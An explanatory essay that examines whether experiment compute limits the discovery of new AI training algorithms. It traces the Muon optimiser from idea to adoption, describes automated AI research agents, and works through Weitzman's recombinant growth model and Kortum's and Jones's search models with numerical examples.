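# Experiment compute as the limit on discovering new AI algorithms

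## What it takes to test an idea in machine learning

Experiment compute is the computing power that AI developers spend on trial training runs to learn which new methods work. People who study AI progress disagree about how much it limits the pace. Those who think it is a major limit draw on a 1998 growth model by the economist Martin Weitzman, in which possible new ideas soon outnumber what anyone can test, so growth comes to depend on testing capacity. Others expect developers to find ways around a shortage of compute, or good ideas to run short first. The dispute matters more now that AI systems do part of the research, because even if they propose thousands of methods, testing those methods still takes compute.

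A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, can contain billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets their values. For a language model, the training software feeds the network text in small pieces (tokens), measures how badly it predicts the next piece (the loss), and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. An algorithmic improvement is a change to the procedure that produces a better model with the same amount of computing. It may change the architecture (how the network's parts connect), the optimiser (the rule that sets how far each parameter moves at each step), the choice of data, or the training method, for instance by adding a stage in which the model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

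Researchers can often give a reason why a change should help, but they can rarely prove it on paper, because the result depends on how the change interacts with the data and the rest of the training recipe. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives a small example from Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models. The company's AI agents had built a record-setting training recipe from many separate tricks. Only after the agents removed the tricks one at a time and reran the training did anyone know that some of them had been making the recipe worse. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that software progress comes from trying ideas and seeing which ones work.

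### One idea from proposal to adoption

The history of an optimiser called Muon shows the usual stages. AdamW, which adjusts the step size of each parameter separately, was the default optimiser for neural networks for nearly a decade, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. It keeps a running average of recent corrections to that matrix, called the momentum. This average is itself a matrix M, which factors into USVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and S holds the strength of each direction. Usually a few directions have most of the strength. Muon replaces M with something close to UVᵀ, which gives every direction equal strength, so that weak but informative directions also get a full-sized step. Computing UVᵀ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication known as Newton–Schulz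 iterations.

Getting that far takes almost no computing. The cost is cognitive labour: thinking, designing and coding, whether people or AI systems do it.

The next step is a small training run. In early results reported in *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), Muon cut the time needed to train a classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, from 3.3 seconds to 2.6 on an A100, a data-centre chip. It also improved the speed record for training a language model to the level of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters, tiny by current standards) by a factor of 1.35. At this size a run takes seconds or hours, and the researcher's time costs more than the chip's.

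A result like that is meaningful only when compared with a baseline, the existing method run under the same conditions. In its guide to machine learning experiments, Google advises developers to measure a baseline first and then make one small change at a time. It also advises repeating runs, because chance differences between them can look like an improvement. Every method also has settings, such as the learning rate (the overall step size), and a new method can look bad simply because nobody has tuned it. Trying two optimisers at five learning rates each, and running each combination three times, takes 30 runs for a single idea. Prime Intellect's agents did not always retune the learning rate when they tried a new optimiser, and the company suspects that they discarded some good directions as a result.

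Even a careful comparison may not produce a single winner. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) started AdamW and Muon from identical networks, two for language and two for images. Given equal data, Muon reached a lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons. Measured by training time, Muon won only on images, and AdamW led on language because Muon's calculations took over half of the training time. Muon's results also worsened more than AdamW's when the experimenters picked settings at random. These were small models on one chip, so the training times may not carry over to a large cluster. Still, the experiment shows that "better" can mean less data, less time or less tuning, and a developer has to decide which matters most.

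Scaling up brought problems that had not appeared in the small runs. *MuonAll* (2025) reports that J. Liu and colleagues had to add weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero, and adjust the size of the updates before Muon worked for large language models. They then trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token, on 5.7 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token), that run took about 10²³ arithmetic operations. At this scale, compute is the main expense and the wait is long. People or AI agents also have to watch the run, repair what breaks and interpret the result afterwards.

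A larger trial may still miss a fault that appears only at the largest scale. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) examined whether the low-compute Newton–Schulz approximation from the small speed-record experiments stays accurate as models grow. It does for most layers, but in some late layers the relevant quantities shrink so quickly with model size that the approximation will fail at frontier scale if left unchanged. Developers who know about the fault can fix it easily enough by using more iterations or better-tuned coefficients.

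Developers adopted Muon within about two years. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, used it for Kimi K2, and *MeqMuon* (2026) gives the settings for that model and for DeepSeek-V4, from another Chinese developer. Later adopters often run their own tests. For example, the team behind a set of Portuguese language models first compared AdamW alone with a combination of AdamW and Muon on about 25 billion tokens (*Tucano 2 Cool*, 2026). The combination trained more steadily, with less than half the volatility in its gradients (the corrections computed at each step). The team then used it for the full run, with Muon on the attention and feed-forward weights and AdamW on the rest. So an idea that has already worked elsewhere can still use up experiment compute each time a new team tries it.

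### Experiments, training and inference

Developers use the same kinds of chips for several purposes, and the argument over what limits the discovery of new algorithms depends on distinguishing them. Training compute is used for the final training run of a model meant for use. Experiment compute, or research compute, is used for the trial runs before and alongside that run. Inference compute is used to run trained models, including to answer customers' questions and to run AI agents that do research.

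A single research project can draw on two of these at once. Prime Intellect's agents used about 14,000 hours of experiment compute on H200 chips for their trial runs. They also used inference compute to process 23.9 billion tokens while reading, planning and writing code. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that researchers at OpenAI each run up inference bills of as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. This spending covers the agents' cognitive labour but not the training runs needed to test their ideas.

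What the experiments are meant to raise is software efficiency, the amount of capability an algorithm yields per unit of compute. The usual symbol is A. If C is the training compute, then

effective compute = A × C.

The optimiser Muon, for example, reached any given loss with 48–52% of the operations that AdamW needed, according to a later paper of the same name (*Muon*, 2025). For that kind of training, switching from AdamW to Muon therefore roughly doubles A, so a run of 10²⁵ operations matches an AdamW run about twice as large. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the AI company Anthropic has called such innovations "compute multipliers". Two that each double A will together quadruple it if they don't interfere with each other, and developers have to run the combination to find out whether they do.

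Finding multipliers takes both cognitive labour and experiment compute. According to Tadepalli, a team with no chips never learns which of its ideas are good, and chips sit idle or run pointless jobs if there is no team to use them. People can accept this and still disagree widely about how easily more of one could make up for less of the other.

### How many tests does a budget buy?

The number of ideas a company can test with a fixed amount of compute depends on the size of each test. A company with 10²⁷ operations available for experiments could run 10 trials of 10²⁶ operations each, or 100,000 trials of 10²². Prime Intellect's runs were much smaller, averaging about 1.4 chip-hours, or something like 10¹⁸ operations. The same compute would cover around a billion runs of that size.

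Larger trials also take longer to produce results. Suppose the company's chips need 100 days to use the whole budget. One trial of 10²⁶ operations then uses every chip for ten days, so the company gets ten rounds of trials and can use each result to choose the next trial. With trials of 10²² operations, it can run a thousand at once, each using a thousandth of the chips for a day. It then gets a hundred rounds, with a thousand results to learn from in each.

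Small trials give the company many more results, but it needs to know what will work in its final run. If that run also takes 10²⁷ operations, a trial of 10²⁶ is a tenth of its size. That makes the trial a near-frontier experiment, meaning one whose size is a substantial fraction of the largest current training runs. A trial of 10²² is a hundred-thousandth the size of the final run. A hundred thousand results at that size are of little use if the ranking of methods changes as scale increases, but a company that can run only ten larger trials needs to choose them carefully.

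### Automated researchers in late 2026

An automated researcher is an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets machine learning experiments with little human help. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes an early one, The AI Scientist, which produces ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses the data and writes the paper. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a conference workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) presents a newer system that adds its own baselines and ablations (reruns with one component removed) and uses a controller to manage many research agents in parallel.

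Inside the AI companies, agents mostly do pieces of this work under direction. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that, at the end of November, agents were writing and running code, fixing research infrastructure and carrying out experiments. In some projects they also proposed and tested their own ideas, but people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI estimates that agents in October finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success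 Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

Prime Intellect's project gives the closest view of such agents working on a problem like Muon's. The company had two agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, try to reduce the number of training steps a 124-million-parameter model needs to reach a fixed loss. They could change only the optimiser and related settings. In two weeks they made about 10,000 runs, with around 100 human interventions, and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. They were very good at sweeping through settings and combining known methods, but when the company required new ideas, none of those ideas beat the baseline.

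Stronger models have had trouble with new ideas too. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 chip-hours each to invent a training technique, and the better one achieved 15% of the gain from a method that human researchers had published. Both models have since had successors, and Owen and Bye say progress has been exceptionally fast.

Prime Intellect's agents were able to complete about 700 runs a day because each run was tiny. A trial of 10²⁶ operations needs the same chips for ten days whether a person or a machine thought of it. When ideas become easy to propose, testing them may limit how fast research advances.

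## Weitzman's model: why testing comes to limit growth

A plant breeder with ten varieties of wheat can make 45 different crosses between them. Most will be no better than their parents, so the breeder grows them in plots to find the good ones. Each good cross joins the collection, and the first makes ten new crosses possible, one with each of the original varieties. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, uses an agricultural research station like this as an analogy for how a whole economy produces knowledge. In recombinant growth, new ideas come from combining existing ones, and each success can be used in further combinations.

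Thomas Edison searched for a light bulb filament in much the same way, trying thousands of materials with the rest of his lamp before he found one that worked. Other inventors could then combine light bulbs with cars to make headlights.

*Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) traces the idea that innovation consists of new combinations to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, writing in 1934. Weitzman later built the idea into a theory of growth. His main claim is that the final limit on growth is less the supply of new ideas than "our ability to process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

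### From 100 ideas to 153 million pairs

Suppose a society starts with 100 useful ideas, people can combine any two of them, and one pair in 100 produces a new useful idea. There are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, so testing them all gives 49 new ideas, rounding down. The society now has 149 ideas, which make 11,026 pairs. People have already tested 4,950 of those, leaving 6,076 for the second round. The table shows the later rounds for as long as the society tests every pair.

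| Round | Useful ideas at the start | Untested pairs | New useful ideas | Growth in the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | 49% |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 | 40% |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 | 51% |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 | 89% |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 | 214% |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 | 840% |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 | 8,696% |

For three rounds, this could look like growth at a steady percentage. (The dip in round 2 occurs because round 1 cleared the backlog of untested pairs.) Then growth accelerates, because a new idea can pair with every existing one. With about 100 ideas, a new one creates about 100 untested pairs, and one of those works, so each new idea leads to one more. With 2,000 ideas, a new one leads to about 20 more.

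A society that starts with few ideas may never reach that point. If it starts with 50, each new idea leads on average to less than one more, and the total levels off at about 90.

*Endogenous Recombinant Growth through Market Production of Knowledge and Intellectual Property Rights* (Marchese, Marsiglio and colleagues, 2014) describes this first part of the model as a potential to grow faster than exponentially, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Other models of combination have the same feature. In *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019), groups of items combine at random and old items sometimes disappear, but a long period of little growth is still followed by a sudden explosion.

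If every pair of inventions had the same chance of producing a new one, the number added each year would rise with the square of the number that already existed. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014) compared this prediction with the history of US patents. The most recent of three periods seems consistent with it, while in the two earlier periods the number added rose less steeply than predicted. Patents are a rough measure of invention, though, since inventors may have started to patent a larger share of what they made.

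### When the society can't pay for every test

So far the example has treated testing as free. Suppose instead that each test costs $1 million, each round lasts a year, and the society's output stays at $21 trillion a year, about that of the United States in 2020. Round 6 then costs $1.6 trillion, less than 8% of a year's output. Round 7 would cost $153 trillion, more than seven times a year's output.

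A bigger budget postpones the problem only briefly. With ten times the output, the society could pay for round 7, but round 8 would have about 1.2 trillion untested pairs, and testing them would cost over 5,000 times that larger output. The shortage comes sooner if people combine three ideas at a time. A hundred ideas make 161,700 triples, and if those succeed at the same rate, the second round has about 842 million triples to test.

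Growth therefore has two phases. While the society can test every pair, the pace of growth depends on the supply of ideas, and growth accelerates. Once there are more pairs than its budget lets it test, the pace depends on testing capacity, the number of candidates people can try in a given period.

This does not stop growth, because the society pays for tests out of its output, and output grows. Suppose it spends a tenth of its output on testing. In round 7 that buys 2.1 million tests, enough for 1.4% of the untested pairs, and yields 21,000 new ideas. The stock rises from 17,591 to 38,591. If output rises in proportion to the stock of ideas, it reaches $46 trillion in round 8, and a tenth of that buys 4.6 million tests and yields 46,000 new ideas. The stock grows by 119% in both rounds, and will keep growing at that yearly rate as long as the society spends the same share. The rate is unrealistically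 high because the starting numbers are invented, but it no longer rises. The tests also cover a shrinking share of the untested pairs, about 0.6% in round 8.

If the society could never run more than 2.1 million tests a year, however, it would add the same 21,000 ideas every year to a growing stock. Growth would therefore fall from 119% to 54% in the second year and 35% in the third.

### The growth rate in symbols

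The example gives every test the same price and the same odds. The model is more general: it allows people to spend more or less on each candidate, and the odds of success depend on what they spend. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, set it out in the original notation, in which A is the number of useful ideas in the economy. (This is a different quantity from the software efficiency of a training method, which also has the symbol A.)

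If people combine m ideas at a time, the number of possible combinations is

C_m(A) = A! / (m! (A − m)!),

which for pairs is A(A − 1)/2. The candidates for testing in a given period are the combinations that were not possible one period earlier. Their number is

H = C_m(A now) − C_m(A one period ago).

Let J be the resources that the society spends on research in that period, so that each candidate gets J/H. The function π gives the probability that a candidate succeeds when it gets that much. The number of new useful ideas is then

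ΔA = H × π(J/H).

If the number of candidates and the spending both double, the number of new ideas doubles too, just as two identical research stations would produce twice as many varieties as one.

Privileggi (2010), in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, lists what π has to satisfy. Without spending nothing succeeds, so π(0) = 0. More spending always raises the odds, but each extra dollar raises them by less than the one before, and a probability can't exceed 1. The slope of π at zero, written π′(0), is finite. It is the number of successes per dollar when people spend very little on each candidate. In the 100-ideas example, a budget that covers half the pairs gives half the successes, so π rises in a straight line to 1% at an average of $1 million a pair and stays there. Its slope at zero is one success per $100 million. (This flat stretch departs slightly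 from the rule that more spending always helps.)

Both phases follow from the formula for ΔA. When money is plentiful relative to candidates, J/H is large and π is close to its ceiling. Extra money then achieves almost nothing, and the number of new ideas rises in step with H. When candidates are plentiful, J/H is close to zero, where π(J/H) is approximately π′(0) × J/H. The number of candidates then cancels out:

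ΔA ≈ H × π′(0) × J/H = π′(0) × J.

An economy that keeps growing must eventually reach this second situation. Under steady growth, doubling the stock of ideas doubles output but quadruples the number of new pairs in each period, so spending per new pair halves with each doubling. If ideas are combined in threes instead, spending per new combination falls to a quarter.

The cost of a useful idea changes on the way there. Each new idea opens up further combinations, about A of them in the case of pairs. Call that number C′. To get one useful idea out of C′ candidates, the society needs each to succeed with a probability of only 1/C′. If π⁻¹(p) is the spending that gives a candidate the probability p, the expected cost of a useful idea is

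Φ(A) = C′ × π⁻¹(1/C′).

As ideas accumulate, people can spread their spending more thinly across candidates. The first dollars spent on each candidate have the most effect, so Φ falls. Tsur and Zemel show that it approaches 1/π′(0) rather than zero. In the example, this limit is $100 million.

The long-run growth rate takes only a few more lines. Output is

Y = F(K, A × L),

where K is capital (machines and buildings), L is the number of workers, which stays constant, and F is a function whose value doubles when both inputs double. The society spends a fixed share s of output on research, so J = sY, and a fixed share s_K on new capital. Suppose that output, capital and ideas all grow at the same rate g. Capital then grows by gK per period, and this has to equal s_K × Y, so K = s_K × Y/g. In the same way, ideas grow by gA, which equals π′(0) × sY, so A = π′(0) × sY/g. Put these into F, take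 out the common factor Y/g and cancel Y, and the result is

g = F(s_K, s × L × π′(0)).

This is the model's limiting growth rate. Everything on the right is constant, so growth is steady. Privileggi and Ramello (2008), in *IPRs, Knowledge Production, and Endogenous Growth*, state as a theorem that if research gets a constant share of output, the economy ends up growing at a constant positive rate. The number of combinations does not appear in the formula, and Jones (2021) objects to this omission in *Recipes and Economic Growth*.

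A standard form of F shows how much the cost of success matters. Economists often write output as θ × K^α × (AL)^(1−α), where θ is a constant and α is the weight of capital. The growth rate is then

g = θ × s_K^α × (s × L × π′(0))^(1−α).

With α at one third, halving the cost of a useful idea doubles π′(0) and raises the growth rate by 59%. Doubling the share of output that goes to research does the same. Either change makes growth permanently faster but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

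### When growth halts and when it explodes

Growth can be steady only if the cost of a useful idea stops changing. The table shows how fast the stock of ideas grows each year when the price of a test gradually changes, using the earlier society with 17,591 ideas, which still spends a tenth of its output on tests.

| Year | Price stays at $1 million | Price doubles when the stock doubles | Price halves when the stock doubles |
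|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 119% | 119% | 119% |
| 8 | 119% | 54% | 262% |
| 9 | 119% | 35% | 948% |

Combining ideas might get harder because newer ideas are themselves made of many parts, which are harder to fit together. If the price of a test rises as fast as the stock of ideas, the larger budget never buys more than 2.1 million tests, as in the case of fixed testing capacity. If the price rises more slowly, the growth rate takes longer to fall, but it still approaches zero as long as the price rises without limit, even though the society keeps finding ideas. The argument also assumes that ideas are essential to growth, because an economy that could keep raising its output just by adding machines would avoid this slowdown.

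Combining ideas might instead get easier, for instance because some new ideas are better tools for finding the next ones. If the price of a test halves whenever the stock of ideas doubles, the number of tests the society can afford keeps pace with the number of pairs. The growth rate then rises with the stock. In a continuous version of the calculation, the stock becomes infinite at a finite date, which economists call a singularity. No real economy could reach that point, so something the calculation leaves out would have to stop this growth first.

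Growth can also halt because people stop paying for research. Weitzman takes the research share s as given. Tsur and Zemel instead have the society choose its spending so as to get the most out of its consumption over time, with future consumption counting for less at a yearly rate ρ. Research is worth continuing only if the long-run return on investment is greater than ρ. For the standard form of F, this means

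ρ < θ × α × (((1 − α)/α) × L × π′(0))^(1−α).

If useful ideas cost too much, π′(0) is too small to satisfy the condition, and the society does best to let research end, even though it still has plenty of untested combinations.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee sustained growth. A society with too little capital for its stock of knowledge may never find research worth starting, or may start and then give up. Societies that do sustain growth first bring capital and knowledge into balance. Those with a lot of capital relative to knowledge put all their output into research, while those with too little stop research and build up capital. After that, they spend a constant share of output on research, so assuming a fixed s is reasonable in the long run.

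How a society organises its research has less effect on the long-run growth rate. Privileggi and Ramello replaced competing research firms with a single monopolist, and Marchese and colleagues had firms sell patents to a government that released the ideas for free. In both versions, economies that keep growing approach the same long-run path as before. However, the monopolist makes each idea more expensive until the economy reaches that path, and with patents some economies may need government help to avoid stagnation.

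### What the result depends on

The mathematics of recombination is well developed, but *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* describes the empirical support for it as limited and in many cases inconclusive. The case for applying it to a particular field therefore depends largely on whether its assumptions are plausible in that field.

The example assumes that one pair in a hundred works whether the society has 100 ideas or 17,591, but nothing about combinations guarantees this steady rate. The model also adds one to A for every idea that works, whether it is a slightly different lamp or the first electric light. People who already have a good lamp mostly want a better one, and the share of candidates that beat the best lamp so far could shrink even if the share that give some light stays at 1%.

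The model also needs each test to have a real cost. If tests were free, the first phase would never end. But the requirement is stricter than that, because π′(0) has to be finite, and this puts a floor under the cost of a success. Suppose that the probability of success rises with the square root of spending instead. Four times the money then doubles a candidate's chances, and the first few cents on each candidate are extraordinarily productive. The formula becomes

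ΔA = b × √(J × H),

where b is a constant, and H no longer cancels. With a hundred times as many candidates and the same budget, the society would spend a hundredth as much on each and get ten times as many successes. Whether testing is the final limit therefore depends on how much people can learn from a very cheap test, and in machine learning the very cheap tests are small training runs.

Finally, the model includes no cheap way to tell which pairs are worth testing. Suppose an expert could throw out nine in ten pairs at no cost without losing a good one. One in ten of the remaining pairs would work, and the cost of a useful idea would fall from $100 million to $10 million. The society with 17,591 ideas would then add 210,000 in a year instead of 21,000. It still couldn't test every remaining pair, since there would be about 15 million and it could afford to test only 2.1 million. Its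 growth rate would be ten times as high but still constant. For growth to accelerate, the expert's judgement would have to keep improving as ideas accumulate, so that the cost of a useful idea kept falling.

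## How much one more test is worth

Weitzman's model counts useful ideas, but a company that trains language models uses only one optimiser for any given set of parameters. An eleventh good optimiser is therefore worth something only if it beats the ten the company already has. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, built a growth model around this kind of search, in which researchers sample possible techniques from a probability distribution and the economy uses the best one they have found. Jones later combined this with Weitzman's recombination. In both Kortum's and Jones's models, the value of a test depends on its chance of producing a new best technique and on how much better that technique is likely to be.

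### The chance of a new best

Suppose a company has tested K optimisers picked at random and is about to test one more. (From here on, K is the number of tests rather than capital.) The new optimiser is as likely as any other to be the best of the K + 1, so its chance is 1/(K + 1), or about 1/K. After 1,000 tests, that is about one in a thousand, whether good optimisers are common or rare. Jones compares this with the chance that today's temperature in Palo Alto is the highest of the last K days.

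Jones's theorem goes a little further, because it covers a company that already knows how good its best result is. Let F̄(x) be the probability that a single draw exceeds x, and let Z be the best of K draws. All K draws fall below x with probability (1 − F̄(x))^K. Now take the x for which F̄(x) = m/K, where m is any positive number. Z falls below this x exactly when F̄(Z) is greater than m/K, so

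Pr[K × F̄(Z) ≥ m] = (1 − m/K)^K,

which approaches e^(−m) as K grows. A quantity that behaves like this has an average of 1, so F̄(Z), the chance that the next draw beats the best, is 1/K multiplied by a luck factor that averages 1. With m = 3 the probability is 5%. One company in twenty will therefore have such a poor best result after 1,000 tests that its next test has more than a 3-in-1,000 chance of beating it.

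Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, adds up each test's chance of beating all earlier ones. The expected number of new bests in K tests is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, or about ln K + 0.577. The first 1,000 tests produce about 7.5 new bests on average, counting the first test, and the next 999,000 produce about 6.9 more. Doubling the number of tests gives an even chance of a new best, since the best result is equally likely to come from either half.

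None of this depends on the distribution, but it does assume that the draws are independent and that the distribution stays the same.

### The size of the improvement

How far the best result rises depends on how quickly very good ideas become rare in the distribution's upper tail. They are extremely rare in a thin tail and only moderately rare in a heavy one. Solving F̄(Z) = 1/K for Z gives approximately the typical best result.

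For a Pareto tail, F̄(x) = x^(−β), where a larger β makes the tail thinner. Setting F̄(Z) = Z^(−β) equal to 1/K gives Z = K^(1/β). For an exponential tail, F̄(x) = e^(−θx), and the same step gives Z = (log K)/θ, using natural logarithms. A normal distribution has an even thinner tail, and its best result grows roughly as √(2 log K). If log x is normally distributed, x is lognormal, and its best result grows roughly as e^(√(2 log K)).

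The table gives typical best results, with θ = 1, β = 3 and standard bell curves. The units are arbitrary, so the useful comparison is along each row.

| Tail | 1,000 tests | 1,000,000 tests | 1,000,000,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| Lognormal | 22 | 116 | 403 |
| Pareto (β = 3) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tests multiplies the best result by about 1.5 with the normal tail, by 2 with the exponential, by 5 with the lognormal and by 10 with the Pareto. The next thousandfold increase multiplies it by 10 again with the Pareto tail, but by less than before with the other three.

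When the productivity of new combinations follows a normal distribution, improvements get harder to find very quickly. Matt Clancy, who writes about the economics of innovation, shows in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* that about one new combination in six beats the best technology so far when that technology has a productivity of 1. When the best has reached 5, people have to try more than 3 million combinations on average to find a better one.

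Kortum wanted to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. If each patent is a new best, and researchers make a growing number of draws, the rising number of draws can offset their falling chance of success, so the flow of patents stays constant. For that flow to give steady percentage growth, the typical patent has to be the same percentage improvement however good the existing technology already is. Kortum proves that only the Pareto tail has this property. If the best so far is x, the chance that a new best is at least y times as good is

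F̄(xy)/F̄(x) = (xy)^(−β)/x^(−β) = y^(−β),

and x has dropped out. With β = 3, a new best is on average 50% better than the old one, at any level. With an exponential tail the average improvement is a fixed amount instead. In the table's units it is 1, which is 14% of a best result of 6.9 but only 7% of 13.8.

Even with a Pareto tail, the gains from more research can be small. In Kortum's model, 1/β is also the percentage by which productivity rises when the accumulated stock of research rises by 1%, and he reports that econometric estimates of this figure are generally below 0.1. At 0.1, a thousand times as much research would only about double productivity. Those estimates cover industrial research in general, though, and machine learning could be quite different.

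### Fixed and growing testing capacity

Suppose two companies have each run 1,000 tests. One continues at 1,000 tests a year. The other runs 1,000 in the first year and then doubles its testing every year, so its cumulative total also doubles each year. The table shows how much each company's typical best result grows each year.

| Tail | Year 1, both companies | Year 11, fixed testing | Year 11, doubling |
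|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6.5% | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| Exponential | 10% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| Lognormal | 22% | 2.2% | 15% |
| Pareto (β = 3) | 26% | 2.9% | 26% |

With fixed testing capacity, progress slows under all four tails. Even with the Pareto tail, the first company needs 7 years to double its best result and another 56 to double it again. With exponentially growing capacity, the Pareto tail gives steady growth, but progress still slows under the other three, most gradually under the lognormal.

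A fixed number of tests gives steady growth only if the tail is far heavier. Jones shows that growth is steady if the logarithm of x, rather than x itself, has a Pareto tail with β = 1. He offers this as an illustration and doesn't think it is realistic, partly because it implies much more inequality between firms than economists observe.

If only the best idea counts and the distribution of idea quality has a thin tail, even exponential growth in testing capacity isn't enough for steady growth. This is more pessimistic than Weitzman's model, in which testing that grows with output is enough.

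### How Jones gets steady growth from thin tails

Jones avoids the slowdown by letting the number of draws grow much faster. Researchers can include or leave out each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N possible recipes. Jones assumes that researchers learn how good every recipe is. The number of draws K is then 2^N, and log K = N × log 2, so with an exponential tail the best result rises in proportion to N. If the number of ingredients grows by 3% a year, the best result also grows by 3% a year.

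Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes and twenty make 1,048,576, which is close to the step from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tests. With an exponential tail, doubling the ingredients doubles the best result, from 6.9 to 13.9. Doubling them again to forty doubles the best result again, but makes 1.1 trillion recipes. With a normal tail, the best result rises as √N, where N is the number of ingredients, so if N grows at a steady percentage rate, the best result grows steadily at half that rate. With a lognormal or Pareto tail, growth accelerates.

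In the model, the number of ingredients grows because the population, and with it the number of researchers, keeps growing. Each researcher handles a modest number of new ingredients, but each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes to evaluate.

Clancy points out that progress would slow if each of these evaluations used up resources. Resources can grow exponentially at best, and with thin tails steady progress requires faster growth than that. In machine learning, 10²⁷ operations are enough for a billion runs of Prime Intellect's size, which would cover all the recipes from only about 30 ingredients. Covering 60 ingredients would take a billion times as much compute. A company that doubled its experiment compute every year would add one ingredient a year. With an exponential tail, its best result would rise by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth would fall towards zero.

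Jones's model therefore needs most evaluations to be nearly free. Clancy reads it as a two-stage process in which researchers screen the possibilities at no cost, then spend money only on the promising ones. Jones suggests the same, noting that people can reject most bad combinations at a glance, such as chicken ice cream, the economist George Akerlof's example. Whether researchers can screen training methods this way is a separate question, but if they can't, Jones's model offers no way out of the slowdown.

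Jones has some evidence from patents. After K draws, each new draw has about a 1/K chance of being a new best, so the yearly number of new bests is roughly the percentage growth of K. If patents represent new bests, a constant number each year fits exponential growth in draws, and a rising number fits faster growth. US inventors received around 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, the pattern Kortum set out to explain. In 2019 they received 186,000. Breakthrough patents, which other researchers identified by analysing patent texts, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. Legal changes may have inflated the recent counts, and Jones accepts that none of these measures is perfect. They also cover the whole economy, where a draw may cost very little, so they are weak evidence about a field in which each serious test is a training run.

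### Where machine learning fits

Gains in machine learning usually come as multipliers on software efficiency. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, reports that every frontier AI company regularly finds them: often small ones of about 1.2×, sometimes 2×, and every once in a while 10×. (Dario Amodei runs Anthropic.)

A distribution of gains that looks thin-tailed in logarithms has a heavier tail in the multipliers themselves. If the logarithm of the gain follows a bell curve, the gain is lognormal. If the logarithm has an exponential tail, the gain has a Pareto tail. So even if each extra doubling of efficiency is ten times as rare as the last, efficiency has a Pareto tail, the case in the bottom row of the tables.

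Multipliers can also stack, which a model that keeps only the single best draw leaves out. Suppose a training recipe has ten independent parts, each with a Pareto tail of β = 30. Running a thousand times as many tests on every part improves the best version of each by only 26%, but the ten improvements together make the recipe ten times as efficient. Stacking them has the same effect as a single, much heavier tail of β = 3. Progress still slows under fixed testing capacity unless researchers keep finding new parts to improve.

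Real gains don't fully multiply when combined. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from small language models and measured how much compute each had saved. Most saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a combined gain of 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×, about a third smaller on a log scale.

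A small experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy shows improvements stacking. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he let an AI agent run 700 experiments over two days on the training code of a small language model. The agent found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Under the 1/K rule, 700 independent draws would give about 7 new bests. The agent probably found more because it kept modifying the best version so far instead of starting afresh each time. If it could keep finding improvements at that rate, each batch of the same number of tests would give about the same percentage gain, as in a model that counts successes. But nobody had tuned this code exhaustively. Prime Intellect's agents started from a record that other people had already worked to lower, and they gained only 2% from far more runs.

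*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test. It ran ten AI models on 71 long research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up code for AI chips, and recorded each model's best verified score at regular intervals. Between the first interval and the last, the average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9, while the share of models that improved on a given task fell from 83% to 48%. The first interval doubled the time the models had spent, so independent draws at a constant pace would give a 50% chance of a new best. The last interval made up a fifth or a sixth of the total time, which gives a chance of 17–20%. New bests became rarer, as the rule predicts, but they were always more common than it predicts. Part of the difference is an artefact, since many of the curves average several runs and an average rises when any one run improves. The rest presumably comes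 from models learning from their earlier attempts.

Both results suggest that research by AI agents does better than random draws from a fixed distribution, but neither supports a constant success rate.

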